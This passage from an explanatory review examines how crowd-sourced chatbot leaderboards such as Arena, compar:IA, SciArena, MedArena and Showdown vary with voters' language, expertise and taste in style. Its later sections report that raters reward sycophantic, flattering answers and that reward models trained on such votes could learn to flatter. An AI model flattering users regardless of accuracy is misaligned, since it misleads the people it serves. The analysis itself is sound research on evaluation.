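| Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54 | 17 | 10 | 5 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 | Llama 4 Maverick | 64 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 45% |
| Mistral Medium | Llama 4 Maverick | 127 | 30 | 14 | 19 | 44% |
| o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 115 | 28 | 11 | 10 | 42% |
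| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3 30B | 64 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 42% |

The Russian majority agreed with the Polish and Chinese majorities on the first four pairs and with the English majority on the last. The paper's text lists the thinking version of Opus 4 in the first pair, but its table lists the standard version.

The reversal rate is the chance that two votes drawn at random come from languages with opposite majorities. It depends only on how many votes each language has, so a rate of 47% need not mean deep disagreement. For Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 of the 86 votes are English and 32 are not, so the rate is 2 × 54/86 × 32/86, or 47%, close to the 50% maximum for two opposing sides. The rate would be the same whether 51% or 90% of English voters preferred Opus 4.

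The majorities are uncertain. A sample of five Chinese votes has a margin of error of about 44 percentage points either way. Khalaf and colleagues smooth the data by adding an imaginary win for each model, which makes small samples less extreme but never changes which model is ahead.

Chance could also produce the pattern in the table. In four of the five pairs, English voters prefer one model and voters in the other three languages prefer the other. If two models are evenly matched in every language, this split happens by chance about one time in eight. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so about 32 evenly matched pairs would be enough to produce four such splits.

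The same paper contains better evidence that language matters. Khalaf and colleagues used 80% of the votes to choose a weighted mix of models that would do as well as possible in whichever language it did worst, then tested it on the other 20%. The mix won more often in the lowest-performing languages than a choice based on the pooled votes did. Chance patterns in one set of votes should not carry over to another, so the result suggests that some of the differences between languages are real. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same people may have voted in both sets and because spreading the choice over several models also makes it less sensitive to noise.

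### France's compar:IA

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French Ministry of Culture runs with the government's digital directorate. It opened in October 2024 and works much like Arena. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of its prompts were in French. The government wanted to teach the public about AI models and to publish French-language preference data, which are scarce.

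Voters are unpaid and need no account. The site doesn't collect their age, profession or location, and someone in Brussels or Dakar can vote too, so its results describe people who write in French rather than the French public. Many voters are probably students, because schools and universities use the site widely. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has added the site to its AI course, and the organisers expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through that course in 2026. Nearly a third of prompts are about science, technology or education. Termignon and colleagues think professional questions are underrepresented because users know the site may publish what they write.

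*What Wins a Vote?*, which has an author from compar:IA, compares that site's ranking with Arena's from July 2026. None of the rankings below is adjusted for style.

| Arena ranking | Models in common | Correlation with compar:IA |
|---|---|---|
| All languages | 49 | 0.79 |
| French prompts only | 40 | 0.78 |

A correlation of 0.79 across 49 models means that a typical model is about nine places higher or lower on one site than on the other. If language were the main reason for these differences, compar:IA should match Arena's French ranking more closely than its overall one, but it doesn't. This test is weak because each correlation has a margin of error of 0.1 or more and the two correlations cover different sets of models. Arena's French ranking also rests on fewer votes, and the extra noise lowers its correlation with any other ranking. Still, two groups writing in French produced clearly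 different rankings, so something other than language must matter.

One likely cause is that people ask different questions on the two platforms. By a rough keyword count, about 7% of the compar:IA votes in the study were on coding requests, while software prompts account for about a third of votes on Arena's text ranking. The voters probably differ too, since Arena has many programmers and compar:IA has many students.

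Even a model with the same name may not give the same answers on both sites. Compar:IA at first ran open models without a system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation, while proprietary models usually came with one. Some of the outside companies that run models for the site may also use compressed versions, which can give worse answers.

The French company Mistral does very well on compar:IA's unadjusted ranking. On July 27, 2026, Mistral Medium 2508 was second and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 was 47th. Voters don't see the models' names until they have voted, so a preference for French companies is unlikely to explain the gap. When the site adjusted for length and formatting, Mistral Medium fell to 28th and GPT-5.3 rose to first. Much of Mistral's advantage therefore seems to come from the length and formatting of its answers rather than from better French.

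That doesn't rule out a difference in taste, because French voters might care more about formatting than Arena's voters do. If so, adjusting compar:IA's scores for formatting should bring its ranking closer to Arena's. The correlation did rise in all four of the study's comparisons, but only by 0.01 to 0.07, which is within the margin of error.

Compar:IA is expanding to other European languages, starting with Danish, and aims for tens of thousands of votes in each. This would let researchers compare languages on one site with the same interface, though the voters and their questions could still differ from country to country.

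### India's arenas

Khan (2025), in *Indic LLM-Arena*, announced India's national arena on behalf of AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The arena was a response to existing leaderboards, which the group saw as built around English and Western culture. Anyone can vote, and prompts can mix languages within a sentence, as in Hinglish, the blend of Hindi and English that many Indians write. Khan illustrates the cultural gap with a request for a good housewarming gift. Wine is a common choice in the West, but sweets or an idol of the god Ganesha would suit an Indian housewarming ceremony better.

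The example also shows a weakness in grouping votes by language. An Indian user could ask about the gift in English, and Arena would group the vote with those of American and British users. If Indian users wanted different answers from the other two, the English ranking would average their preferences.

The site launched in November 2025 without a ranking to compare with Arena's, because AI4Bharat was waiting for enough votes to reduce the uncertainty. AI4Bharat also planned separate rankings by language, subject and task, which would leave fewer votes for each.

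AI4Bharat describes the arena as an independent academic project, but Google Cloud supported the launch, and Google's Gemini models compete in the same market. IANS's *Google Cloud powers IIT Madras’ Indic Arena* quotes Mitesh Khapra of AI4Bharat on the need for a neutral benchmark and also covers Google's new capacity for running Gemini in India. Hiding the models' names protects against voters favouring a sponsor's model but not against bias in which models the site includes, although there is no sign of that here.

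In August 2026, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched Voice of India, a broader evaluation platform. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), the platform covers speech in Indian accents and dialects, document processing, safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning.

### Three explanations for differences between languages

If Polish speakers prefer model A to model B while English speakers prefer B, the reason could be that model B writes poor Polish, that Polish speakers ask about different things, or that they want a different kind of answer to the same question. Votes grouped by prompt language cannot separate these explanations, because the language, the questions and the people all change together.

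**Models are plausibly worse in some languages** because their training data are so uneven. Termignon and colleagues note that French made up only 0.16% of the training data for Meta's Llama 2. But this changes a ranking only if some models' quality drops more than others'.

The most direct evidence would come from asking models the same questions in several languages and marking the answers against a fixed standard, so that voters' tastes don't affect the result. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test, built with help from domain experts, that covers 12 languages and ten areas of knowledge. It is a less direct test of this explanation because it measures knowledge of Indian culture as well as language ability, so a model could write fluent Tamil and still fail a question about Tamil food.

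An older Indian study suggests that the strongest models tend to stay ahead across languages. For *Pariksha*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected 90,000 human evaluations of 30 models in ten Indian languages, an average of 9,000 per language and far more than the 50-vote minimum in the Arena study. GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B were consistently among the best in most of the languages. But the 30 models probably differed more in quality than the models at the top of a leaderboard today, so small language effects would have been less likely to change their order.

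**Speakers ask different things.** The difference in coding prompts between compar:IA and Arena supports this explanation for differences between sites. How much it explains differences between languages on one site is less clear. Moondra and colleagues conclude that language matters more than the type of task, because rankings for individual languages differed from the overall ranking much more than rankings for individual tasks did. But the ten task categories they used probably had thousands of votes each, while some languages had a few dozen. Smaller groups would give more extreme rankings even if language and task mattered equally.

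A better comparison would cover one task at a time. If Polish and English speakers still ranked models differently on coding prompts alone, and each group had enough votes, a different mix of tasks could not be the reason. The prompts might still differ in difficulty if one group included more students and the other more professional programmers, since they ask different coding questions.

Testing whether speakers of different languages want different answers requires people from different cultures to judge the same answers in the same language. Arena's votes can't test this, because each voter normally sees answers to their own prompt. HUMAINE comes a little closer, because Americans and Britons share a language, but its participants also chose their own topics, and chance could explain some of the differences between the two countries. PRISM covers more countries, but its regional groups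 are too small for this comparison. The Community Alignment dataset is better suited, because many people judged the same set of answers to some of its prompts.

Bilingual raters could help separate taste from language quality. Researchers could show the same person two models' answers to a question in English, then their answers to the same question in Polish. If Polish speakers prefer model A in Polish but model B in English, the models' command of each language is the likelier cause. If they prefer A in both languages while English speakers prefer B, taste is the likelier cause. Bilingual people may have different tastes from those who speak only one language, so the result might not apply to everyone who writes in Polish.

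## Expertise and profession

A rater's age, country and language mostly affect which answers they prefer. Expertise also affects whether they notice that an answer is wrong. A crowd's ranking could therefore differ from an expert ranking either because experts prefer different answers or because they catch errors that the crowd misses.

### How closely the crowd matches experts

In an early test, Arena's founders had two experts re-judge battles that the crowd had already voted on (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). They took samples of 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, who were Berkeley graduate students, didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle, so their main advantage over the crowd was care rather than professional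 knowledge.

In the table, "by chance" is the agreement we would expect, ignoring ties, if each judge picked GPT-4 Turbo as often as they actually did, but at random.

| Judges compared | Against Llama 2 13B | By chance | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

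Agreement between experts is a rough upper limit, because we can't expect the crowd to agree with an expert more often than another expert does. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer. They put the remaining gap between crowd and experts at 5 to 10 percentage points, and attribute most of it to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

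The paper concludes that the crowd's votes are of decent quality, but the agreement rates are weak evidence for this. GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents that judges would often have agreed by chance. When it faced Llama, the crowd and the first expert agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. The other agreement rates are 4 to 12 percentage points above chance.

A leaderboard only needs the overall win rates to be right, though, so raters don't have to agree on every battle. The crowd's votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 250 Elo points ahead of Llama, while the experts' votes put it 330 to 370 points ahead. Its lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 200 points in the crowd's votes and 270 to 370 in the experts'. Careless votes pull win rates towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models but keeps them in the same order. Today's leading models are only a few points apart,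 however, so if one of them makes errors that are harder to notice, the crowd's mistakes would favour it and could change the order.

Experts also disagree with each other for reasons other than carelessness. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this on an arena where researchers compare answers to questions about scientific literature. For 400 comparisons, they had a second expert from a closely related field judge the same answers. They also asked researchers to repeat their own judgements after at least two weeks.

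| Field | Agreement with another expert | Agreement with own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 87% | 91% |
| Natural science | 82% | 94% |
| Engineering | 82% | 93% |
| Humanities and social science | 78% | 96% |

In every field, researchers agreed with themselves more often than with each other. The gap is only 4 points in healthcare but 18 in the humanities and social sciences, which suggests that experts in those fields want different things. These gaps may somewhat overstate how much experts differ, because researchers repeating a judgement knew what they had wanted from their own question and might have remembered their first choice, while the second expert had neither advantage.

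### Scale AI's test of profession

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a rater's profession affects their votes, using 108,176 Showdown comparisons. They took each rater's most recent job title from their résumé, and an AI model sorted these into 12 professions. They used a likelihood-ratio test to compare the formula with and without profession.

The test statistic was 392.62 on 209 degrees of freedom, the number of extra scores needed for 12 professions and 20 models (11 × 19). By chance alone, the statistic would be about 209 and would exceed 244 only one time in twenty. When Gu and colleagues also controlled for the topic of the prompt, the statistic fell to 304.65, still far above what chance would explain.

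The statistic allows a rough estimate of the effect's size, which significance alone doesn't show. It is about 184 higher than expected by chance, or 0.0017 per comparison. When two models are evenly matched, a profession whose win rate differs from the overall rate by d adds about 4d² per comparison, so d is about 2 percentage points, or 14 Elo points. Controlling for topic lowers d to about 1.5 percentage points, or 10 Elo points.

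A typical profession would therefore barely change the ranking of models whose scores are far apart, but could rearrange most of Arena's top ten, where third and tenth place are 11 points apart. Small professions could differ from the average by more than a typical one does. But the calculation treats all votes as independent, so it overstates the effect if some contributors voted many times.

Controlling for topic removes about half of the excess, so much of the effect comes from what people ask about. Some of the rest probably does too, because professionals and others ask different questions on the same topic. Healthcare workers wrote 11% of all health prompts, but about 24% of those on treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3% of those on sleep and fatigue. An AI classifier rated 51% of legal professionals' prompts and 61% of medical professionals' prompts in their own fields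 as highly difficult.

On Showdown, people outside healthcare wrote 89% of the health prompts, and people outside the legal and policy professions wrote 96% of the legal ones. If Arena's visitors are similar, its medicine ranking mainly reflects what the public thinks of medical answers.

Gu and colleagues looked at coding in more detail, using 32,535 comparisons. Software engineers scored all four Claude 4.5 entries (Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each with and without extended thinking) higher than other people did.

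The scores are relative to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, so if engineers liked that model less than other people did, every other model would score higher with them. The Claude models date from the end of September 2025 or later, and the votes end in November, so their scores rest on at most two months of data. Engineers also ask different coding questions. They and other technology professionals wrote half of the prompts on managing large-scale infrastructure, compared with 30% of all technology prompts. Engineers' preference for Claude could reflect those tasks, their taste in answers, or both.

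### Arenas for specialists

Some arenas recruit specialists instead of looking for them in a general crowd. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where clinicians submit medical questions and compare two answers. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for data science, where users upload a dataset and compare two complete analyses by AI agents.

| | MedArena | SciArena | DSArena |
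|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 357 clinicians | 102 researchers at first, then also the public | 779 users |
| Check of expertise | US clinicians: a verified professional account or provider number. Others: credentials that nobody verifies | First 102: at least two peer-reviewed papers and an hour of training. Public: a check for anomalous voting only | None described |
| Votes | 1,571 | 20,832 | 2,038 |
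| Models | 12 | 47 | 12 |
| First place | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o3 | Claude Opus 5 |

SciArena ranks some models in the opposite order from Arena. Arena placed Gemini 2.5 Pro above GPT-5 at high effort in November 2025 and November 2026. On SciArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro trails GPT-5 by 61 points and OpenAI's o3 by 90. These gaps are too large to be chance, but the voters' expertise may not be the cause. SciArena gives the models the same 30 extracts from scientific papers and removes headings, bold text and lists from their answers, so Gemini cannot benefit from attractive formatting or from knowing facts that the extracts leave out.

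The differences between fields on SciArena are less certain. GPT-5.1 scores 1161 in natural science and 996 in the humanities and social sciences, but it had only 200 battles across all fields. With about 50 battles per field, each score would have a margin of error of nearly 100 points.

DSArena separates models much more than Arena does. Claude Opus 5 leads the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 by 395 points, so it would win about 91% of comparisons between the two. On Arena's late November text ranking, Opus 4.6 is seventh and Opus 5 is outside the top ten. The task probably explains most of this difference, since a model that satisfies people in a short chat may still do poorly when it has to write code, run it and produce a long report. DSArena also doesn't check raters' expertise, so it shows the preferences of people who want data analysed, who may not be data scientists.

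**MedArena** has the strictest checks but the fewest votes. Its clinicians ranked GPT-4o second in the main table, 122 points above OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ninth of ten. Wu and colleagues also name Gemini 2.5 Pro among the top three, although the main table omits it. Rankings by medical specialty are based on too few comparisons to use. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads in neurology with 8 wins in 13 comparisons, but a model of average quality would do at least that well 29% of the time.

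Verifying that raters are clinicians doesn't ensure that they read the answers closely. The clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to judge a pair. Two typical answers together ran to about 8,200 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which would take most people more than five minutes to read. Some clinicians may have read while the answers were still appearing, but many must have skimmed. The graduate students in the Chatbot Arena test, who had no medical licences, took longer and looked things up.

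### Arena's expert ranking

Arena has its own expert ranking, which filters by prompt instead of by rater. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, an AI model reads each prompt and tags it as "expert" if it shows the reasoning or knowledge of a specialist. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. The ranking then uses the votes of whoever submitted those prompts.

The tag can't establish that experts wrote these prompts, although Arena's help page describes them as the work of "expert contributors". One tagged prompt is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economist or a student preparing for an exam could have written it.

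The expert tag picks out prompts that separate models better. The top 30 models span 84 points on expert prompts, compared with an average of 56 on random samples of all prompts. LMArena matched the random samples to the expert set in number of votes, so the wider range isn't due to fewer votes.

The order changes as well. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares general and expert scores for 139 models, using data from December 1, 2025:

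| Model | General score | Expert score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

Grok would win about 51% of comparisons with Opus on general prompts but 35% on expert ones. Models that reason before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9.

The size of the gain for Opus is uncertain. Anthropic had released the model only a week earlier, and a model with 4,000 votes would have about 220 on expert prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 46 points. The gain was also the largest among 139 models, and chance tends to inflate the largest result. But the thinking version of Opus 4.5 gained 52 points, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

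LMArena checked its method by comparing its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks that relies on human experts. The five models it could compare were in the same order on both, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 swapped places. Those two were only 4 points apart on LMArena's expert ranking. This agreement is encouraging, but five models are too few for a firm conclusion.

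The models that do best on hard prompts aren't necessarily the ones professionals prefer. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on Arena's expert prompts than on general ones, but MedArena's clinicians preferred GPT-4o to o1 and o3-mini, which were built for reasoning. One likely reason is that clinicians often ask routine questions, such as how to treat moderate asthma or how to explain a drug to a patient. A ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts might therefore be a poor guide to which model hospital staff would prefer for everyday use.

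### What raters miss

An answer's tone can make its errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write answers of varying assertiveness, then asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers tended to underestimate factual errors more when the answer sounded assertive. Factual accuracy also counted for too little in the overall preference scores. The models were weak by current standards, and newer models' errors may be harder to find.

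Citations offer a more recent example. Zhao and colleagues used an AI model to check whether each citation supported the answer, then estimated how citations affected votes. They compared their results with those from Search Arena, where general users judge answers that draw on web searches. A positive number means that the feature makes an answer more likely to win:

| | SciArena | Search Arena |
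|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the answer | +0.155 | +0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant (on SciArena, also contradictory) | −0.154 | +0.27 |

The researchers who voted on SciArena rewarded relevant citations and penalised irrelevant ones. General users on another site rewarded both almost equally, which suggests that they noticed the citations but rarely checked them. The two sites have different prompts and interfaces, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. But researchers know what a citation in their field should support, and it is hard to see why anyone would knowingly prefer an irrelevant one.

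Sun and colleagues looked for cases where good presentation conflicted with correctness. In 37 of 500 comparisons, three AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these 37 cases (40.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 25% to 56%, so users may have been indifferent to correctness rather than drawn to the less correct report. The AI judges chose the more correct report 68% to 78% of the time, but this comparison is biased in their favour because they had decided which report was more correct. A statistician's independent judgement would be a better standard.

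Users seem to care about accuracy even when they can't assess it well. On DSArena, they cited "more accurate" in 48.5% of the votes that included reasons. Specialists can sometimes identify the exact mistake. One MedArena user rejected an answer about a microscope image because it described a structure that wasn't there and missed a tangle characteristic of Alzheimer's disease. A rater without training in pathology would have had to guess which answer was right.

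Experts don't always put accuracy first either. Wu and colleagues sorted the reasons clinicians gave for 153 of their votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. The two answers being compared may usually both have been accurate enough, or the clinicians may not have checked.

### Satisfaction as the goal

Arguably, a leaderboard doesn't have to measure what experts think. Scale AI designed Showdown to reflect people's preferences in natural, everyday chat, and describes its users as a broad, casual audience. It found that the thinking versions of Claude models did better than the standard versions on difficult prompts, but these prompts were too rare to affect the overall result. A company that wants a chatbot for ordinary questions could reasonably prefer the faster standard version, even if specialists would choose the slower thinking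 version.

Lay people can also be better judges than experts. A clinician who asks for a simple explanation of a diagnosis and votes for the clearer answer is guessing what a patient would understand, which a patient could judge directly.

The reply is convincing for tone, length and clarity, but less convincing for facts. People vote before they act on an answer, so their votes measure satisfaction before they discover any errors. Someone who preferred a confident answer about a drug dose would presumably change their vote after learning the dose was wrong. An arena could test this by showing voters an expert's corrections and letting them vote again. The changed votes would show which errors voters had missed, and the rest would be better evidence of a real difference in taste.

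## Which behaviours raters reward in different datasets

Researchers can estimate which traits raters reward by comparing winning answers with losing ones. But each model has many traits at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. If a strong model happens to write long answers, long answers will win often even if no rater cares about length.

### Separating a trait from the model

The usual solution is to add the trait to the Bradley-Terry formula:

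P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B + γ × difference in trait))

The software estimates γ (gamma) and the models' scores together from the votes. If γ is positive, raters favour the answer with more of the trait. The scores here use natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 174 Elo points.

γ can be estimated separately from the scores because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time when A's answer is longer and 45% of the time when it is shorter. If A's answer is longer in nine battles out of ten, A wins 58.5% overall and leads by about 60 Elo points. The formula attributes most of that lead to length. It predicts that with answers of equal length, A would win about 53% of the time and lead by 18 points.

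LMSYS, which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced this method there as "style control" in *Does style matter?* (2024). It covers length, headings, bold text and lists. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their total. An extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore matters far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249. If LMSYS measured each trait in standard deviations, as is usual, a typical difference in length was worth about 43 Elo points, compared with 3 to 5 points for each kind of formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the γ for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. The estimated effect of one trait therefore depends on which other traits the formula includes.

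Style control moved Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These changes don't prove that style had fooled voters. A step-by-step answer is longer and may also be more likely to be right, as LMSYS acknowledges, so correcting for length could remove some credit for correctness. It is also hard to change one style trait without affecting others. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) found that asking a chatbot to be concise made it seem less expert to an AI judge.

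Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and tone to the formula. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This raw figure doesn't account for differences between the models, but positive tone still had a strong effect in the fitted formula. With the new controls, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

### Style control on Showdown

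On Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the votes that picked a winner. Scale AI controls for length, formatting, loading time and which model the user was already talking to.

Scale AI's September 2025 report shows how each control changed the ranks of 13 models. Seven of them were:

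| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most when the ranking controlled for length. Controlling for formatting alone raised o3, which often left out formatting, by four places, but the other controls cancelled the gain.

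Users favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought, but also accepts that a factor missing from the formula could explain the preference. Models that reason before answering, for example, are slower and may give better answers. If so, controlling for loading time would penalise these models for the reasoning that improved their answers.

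Whether to remove the effect of length depends partly on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chatbot for people who like detailed answers might want the uncontrolled ranking. The control also uses the same γ for all raters, so it corrects for the pool's average taste, even though some raters prefer short answers and others prefer long ones.

### Flattery and substance in HUMAINE

Prolific made similar estimates from 49,383 HUMAINE votes. It used an AI judge to score each conversation for traits such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user regardless of whether the answer is right. It reports the effects as odds ratios, so a ratio of 1.28 means that a one-standard-deviation advantage in a trait multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28. The last column below converts this into a win rate for two otherwise evenly matched answers.

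| Trait | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, model strength fixed | Win rate, model strength fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Raters reward sycophancy, but less than they reward useful answers. They weren't rewarding sycophantic answers just for being more useful, because sycophancy had almost no correlation with substance (0.04) and its effect was unchanged when Prolific controlled for substance. Raters also rewarded engagement (1.31) and attention to the user's situation (1.21), and slightly penalised answers whose confidence matched the evidence (0.91).

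The pooled figure for sycophancy is higher because it mixes the effect of flattery with other differences between models. Suppose raters don't care about flattery and model A beats model B 60% of the time. If A flatters the user in 60% of its answers and B in 30%, then when only one answer is flattering, it is usually A's. The flattering answer therefore wins about 56% of those comparisons. Holding the models fixed removes this apparent reward for flattery.

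Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to differences between models, which it describes as weak models that happen to be sycophantic. But such models would lower the pooled figure. If B flattered more than A in the example, flattering answers would win only 44% of the time. The pooled figure would be too high only if raters tended to prefer the more sycophantic models for other reasons, which is hard to reconcile with Prolific's statement that models that lean on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking.

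Errors by the AI judge could explain part of the gap. Once the model is held constant, the estimate relies on smaller differences between answers, which scoring errors obscure more than large ones. Such errors usually push an odds ratio towards 1, so the true odds ratio for flattery could be higher than 1.12.

Prolific warns that a model trained on the pooled votes would learn to flatter as if raters rewarded flattery more than twice as much as they do. This risk is real, but its size is uncertain because a reward model is trained on the whole answer. It can therefore learn to reward some of the strong models' other qualities directly, instead of attributing their whole effect to flattery.

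Sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence make little difference to the leaderboard overall. Prolific built an experimental ranking that removes their effects, and it correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th, but most of the leading models moved by three places or fewer.

### Why length wins on one site and not the other

Raters favour longer answers on Showdown but not on HUMAINE. Differences between models can't explain this, because longer answers do slightly worse in both of Prolific's HUMAINE columns and better on Showdown even in the style-control formula.

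The two companies probably measured different things. Scale AI counted tokens. Prolific says that only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the two. If it had counted words and length hardly mattered, that figure would be close to half, so an AI judge probably scored verbosity and rated most pairs as equal. The judge may have been detecting padding, which raters can dislike while still liking longer answers that contain more information. Prolific similarly says that when an answer is long because it is complete, it wins because of its completeness.

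The size of the difference in length also matters. A gap of 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, so one of the answers may be very brief or incomplete. The typical gap on HUMAINE is probably much smaller. HUMAINE's participants also judged whole conversations and may have tired of long answers by the end, while Showdown's users compared one answer with another.

Differences between the raters are a less convincing explanation. Scale AI's contributors may have learned from written guidelines to value thorough answers, but Chen and colleagues found that raters in PRISM, who came from the same panel as HUMAINE's, also preferred longer answers. The models in PRISM were told to stay under 50 words, so a longer answer had only an extra sentence or two. Raters could like that added detail and still dislike very long answers.

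### Traits that win in one dataset and lose in another

Style control can test only the traits that someone thought to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used software to find traits instead. They trained a small neural network on the differences between paired answers, and it learned 32 features for each dataset. An AI model then described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held fixed.

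They analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's early training data | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
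| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |

The features differ between datasets, so Movva and colleagues also had an AI judge look for the same traits in 10,000 pairs of responses from each of five datasets. Some traits were preferred in one dataset and disliked in another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, which was the trait PRISM's participants disliked most.

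The datasets differ in their tasks as well as their raters, so these reversals don't show that the groups would disagree about the same answer. PRISM asked people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where a joke is more likely to seem out of place. On Reddit, the raters were readers voting on other people's comments. Many of Anthropic's labels marked the less harmful answer, so the dislike of harmful answers there partly reflects the task. On Arena, the person who asks for an explicit story also votes on the answers, and is unlikely to choose a model that declined to write it.

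Movva and colleagues also didn't control for which model wrote each answer. If the models that refuse more often on Arena also write worse answers, the 31-point penalty for refusing partly reflects those worse answers, much as differences between models inflated the reward for flattery in Prolific's pooled votes. But in the examples with the strongest refusal feature, voters almost always preferred an answer that complied with a sexual or otherwise harmful request to one that refused, which is hard to attribute to general quality.

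A small number of such votes can change both a reward model and a ranking. The researchers reversed the 1,000 Arena votes with the strongest refusal feature and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and it did no worse on other tests. Recalculating the Elo scores with the same votes reversed moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, so it has roughly twice the effect of deleting it.

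Raters in the same dataset can have opposite preferences. In Community Alignment, raters differed most on formatting. Most preferred lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The strength of this preference varied with age, education and gender, while attitudes to environmental advice varied with country and politics. The published tests show that these group differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but don't measure how large they are. Learning each person's taste for lists from 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices only slightly, by about one point on a measure of accuracy.

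### When the answers are too alike

A rater can reward a trait only if one answer has more of it than the other. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every model offers secular advice, a rater who would have preferred religious comfort can't show that preference by voting.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a paper by researchers mainly at Meta, compared the answers people prefer with the answers AI models give. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among prepared answers to everyday questions, then had 21 models answer the same questions. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In English, all the models leaned towards secular and self-expressive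 values, which the researchers calculate matches only 41% of people.

The 41% figure probably exaggerates how much people differ. About 14 of the 20 questions each participant saw concerned these two dimensions, so each score rests on about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers could easily end up in any of the four combinations of values. The main analysis also left out choices of a fourth answer, which a Llama model had written without special instructions. If many people were happy with that answer, ordinary chatbots serve them better than the figure suggests.

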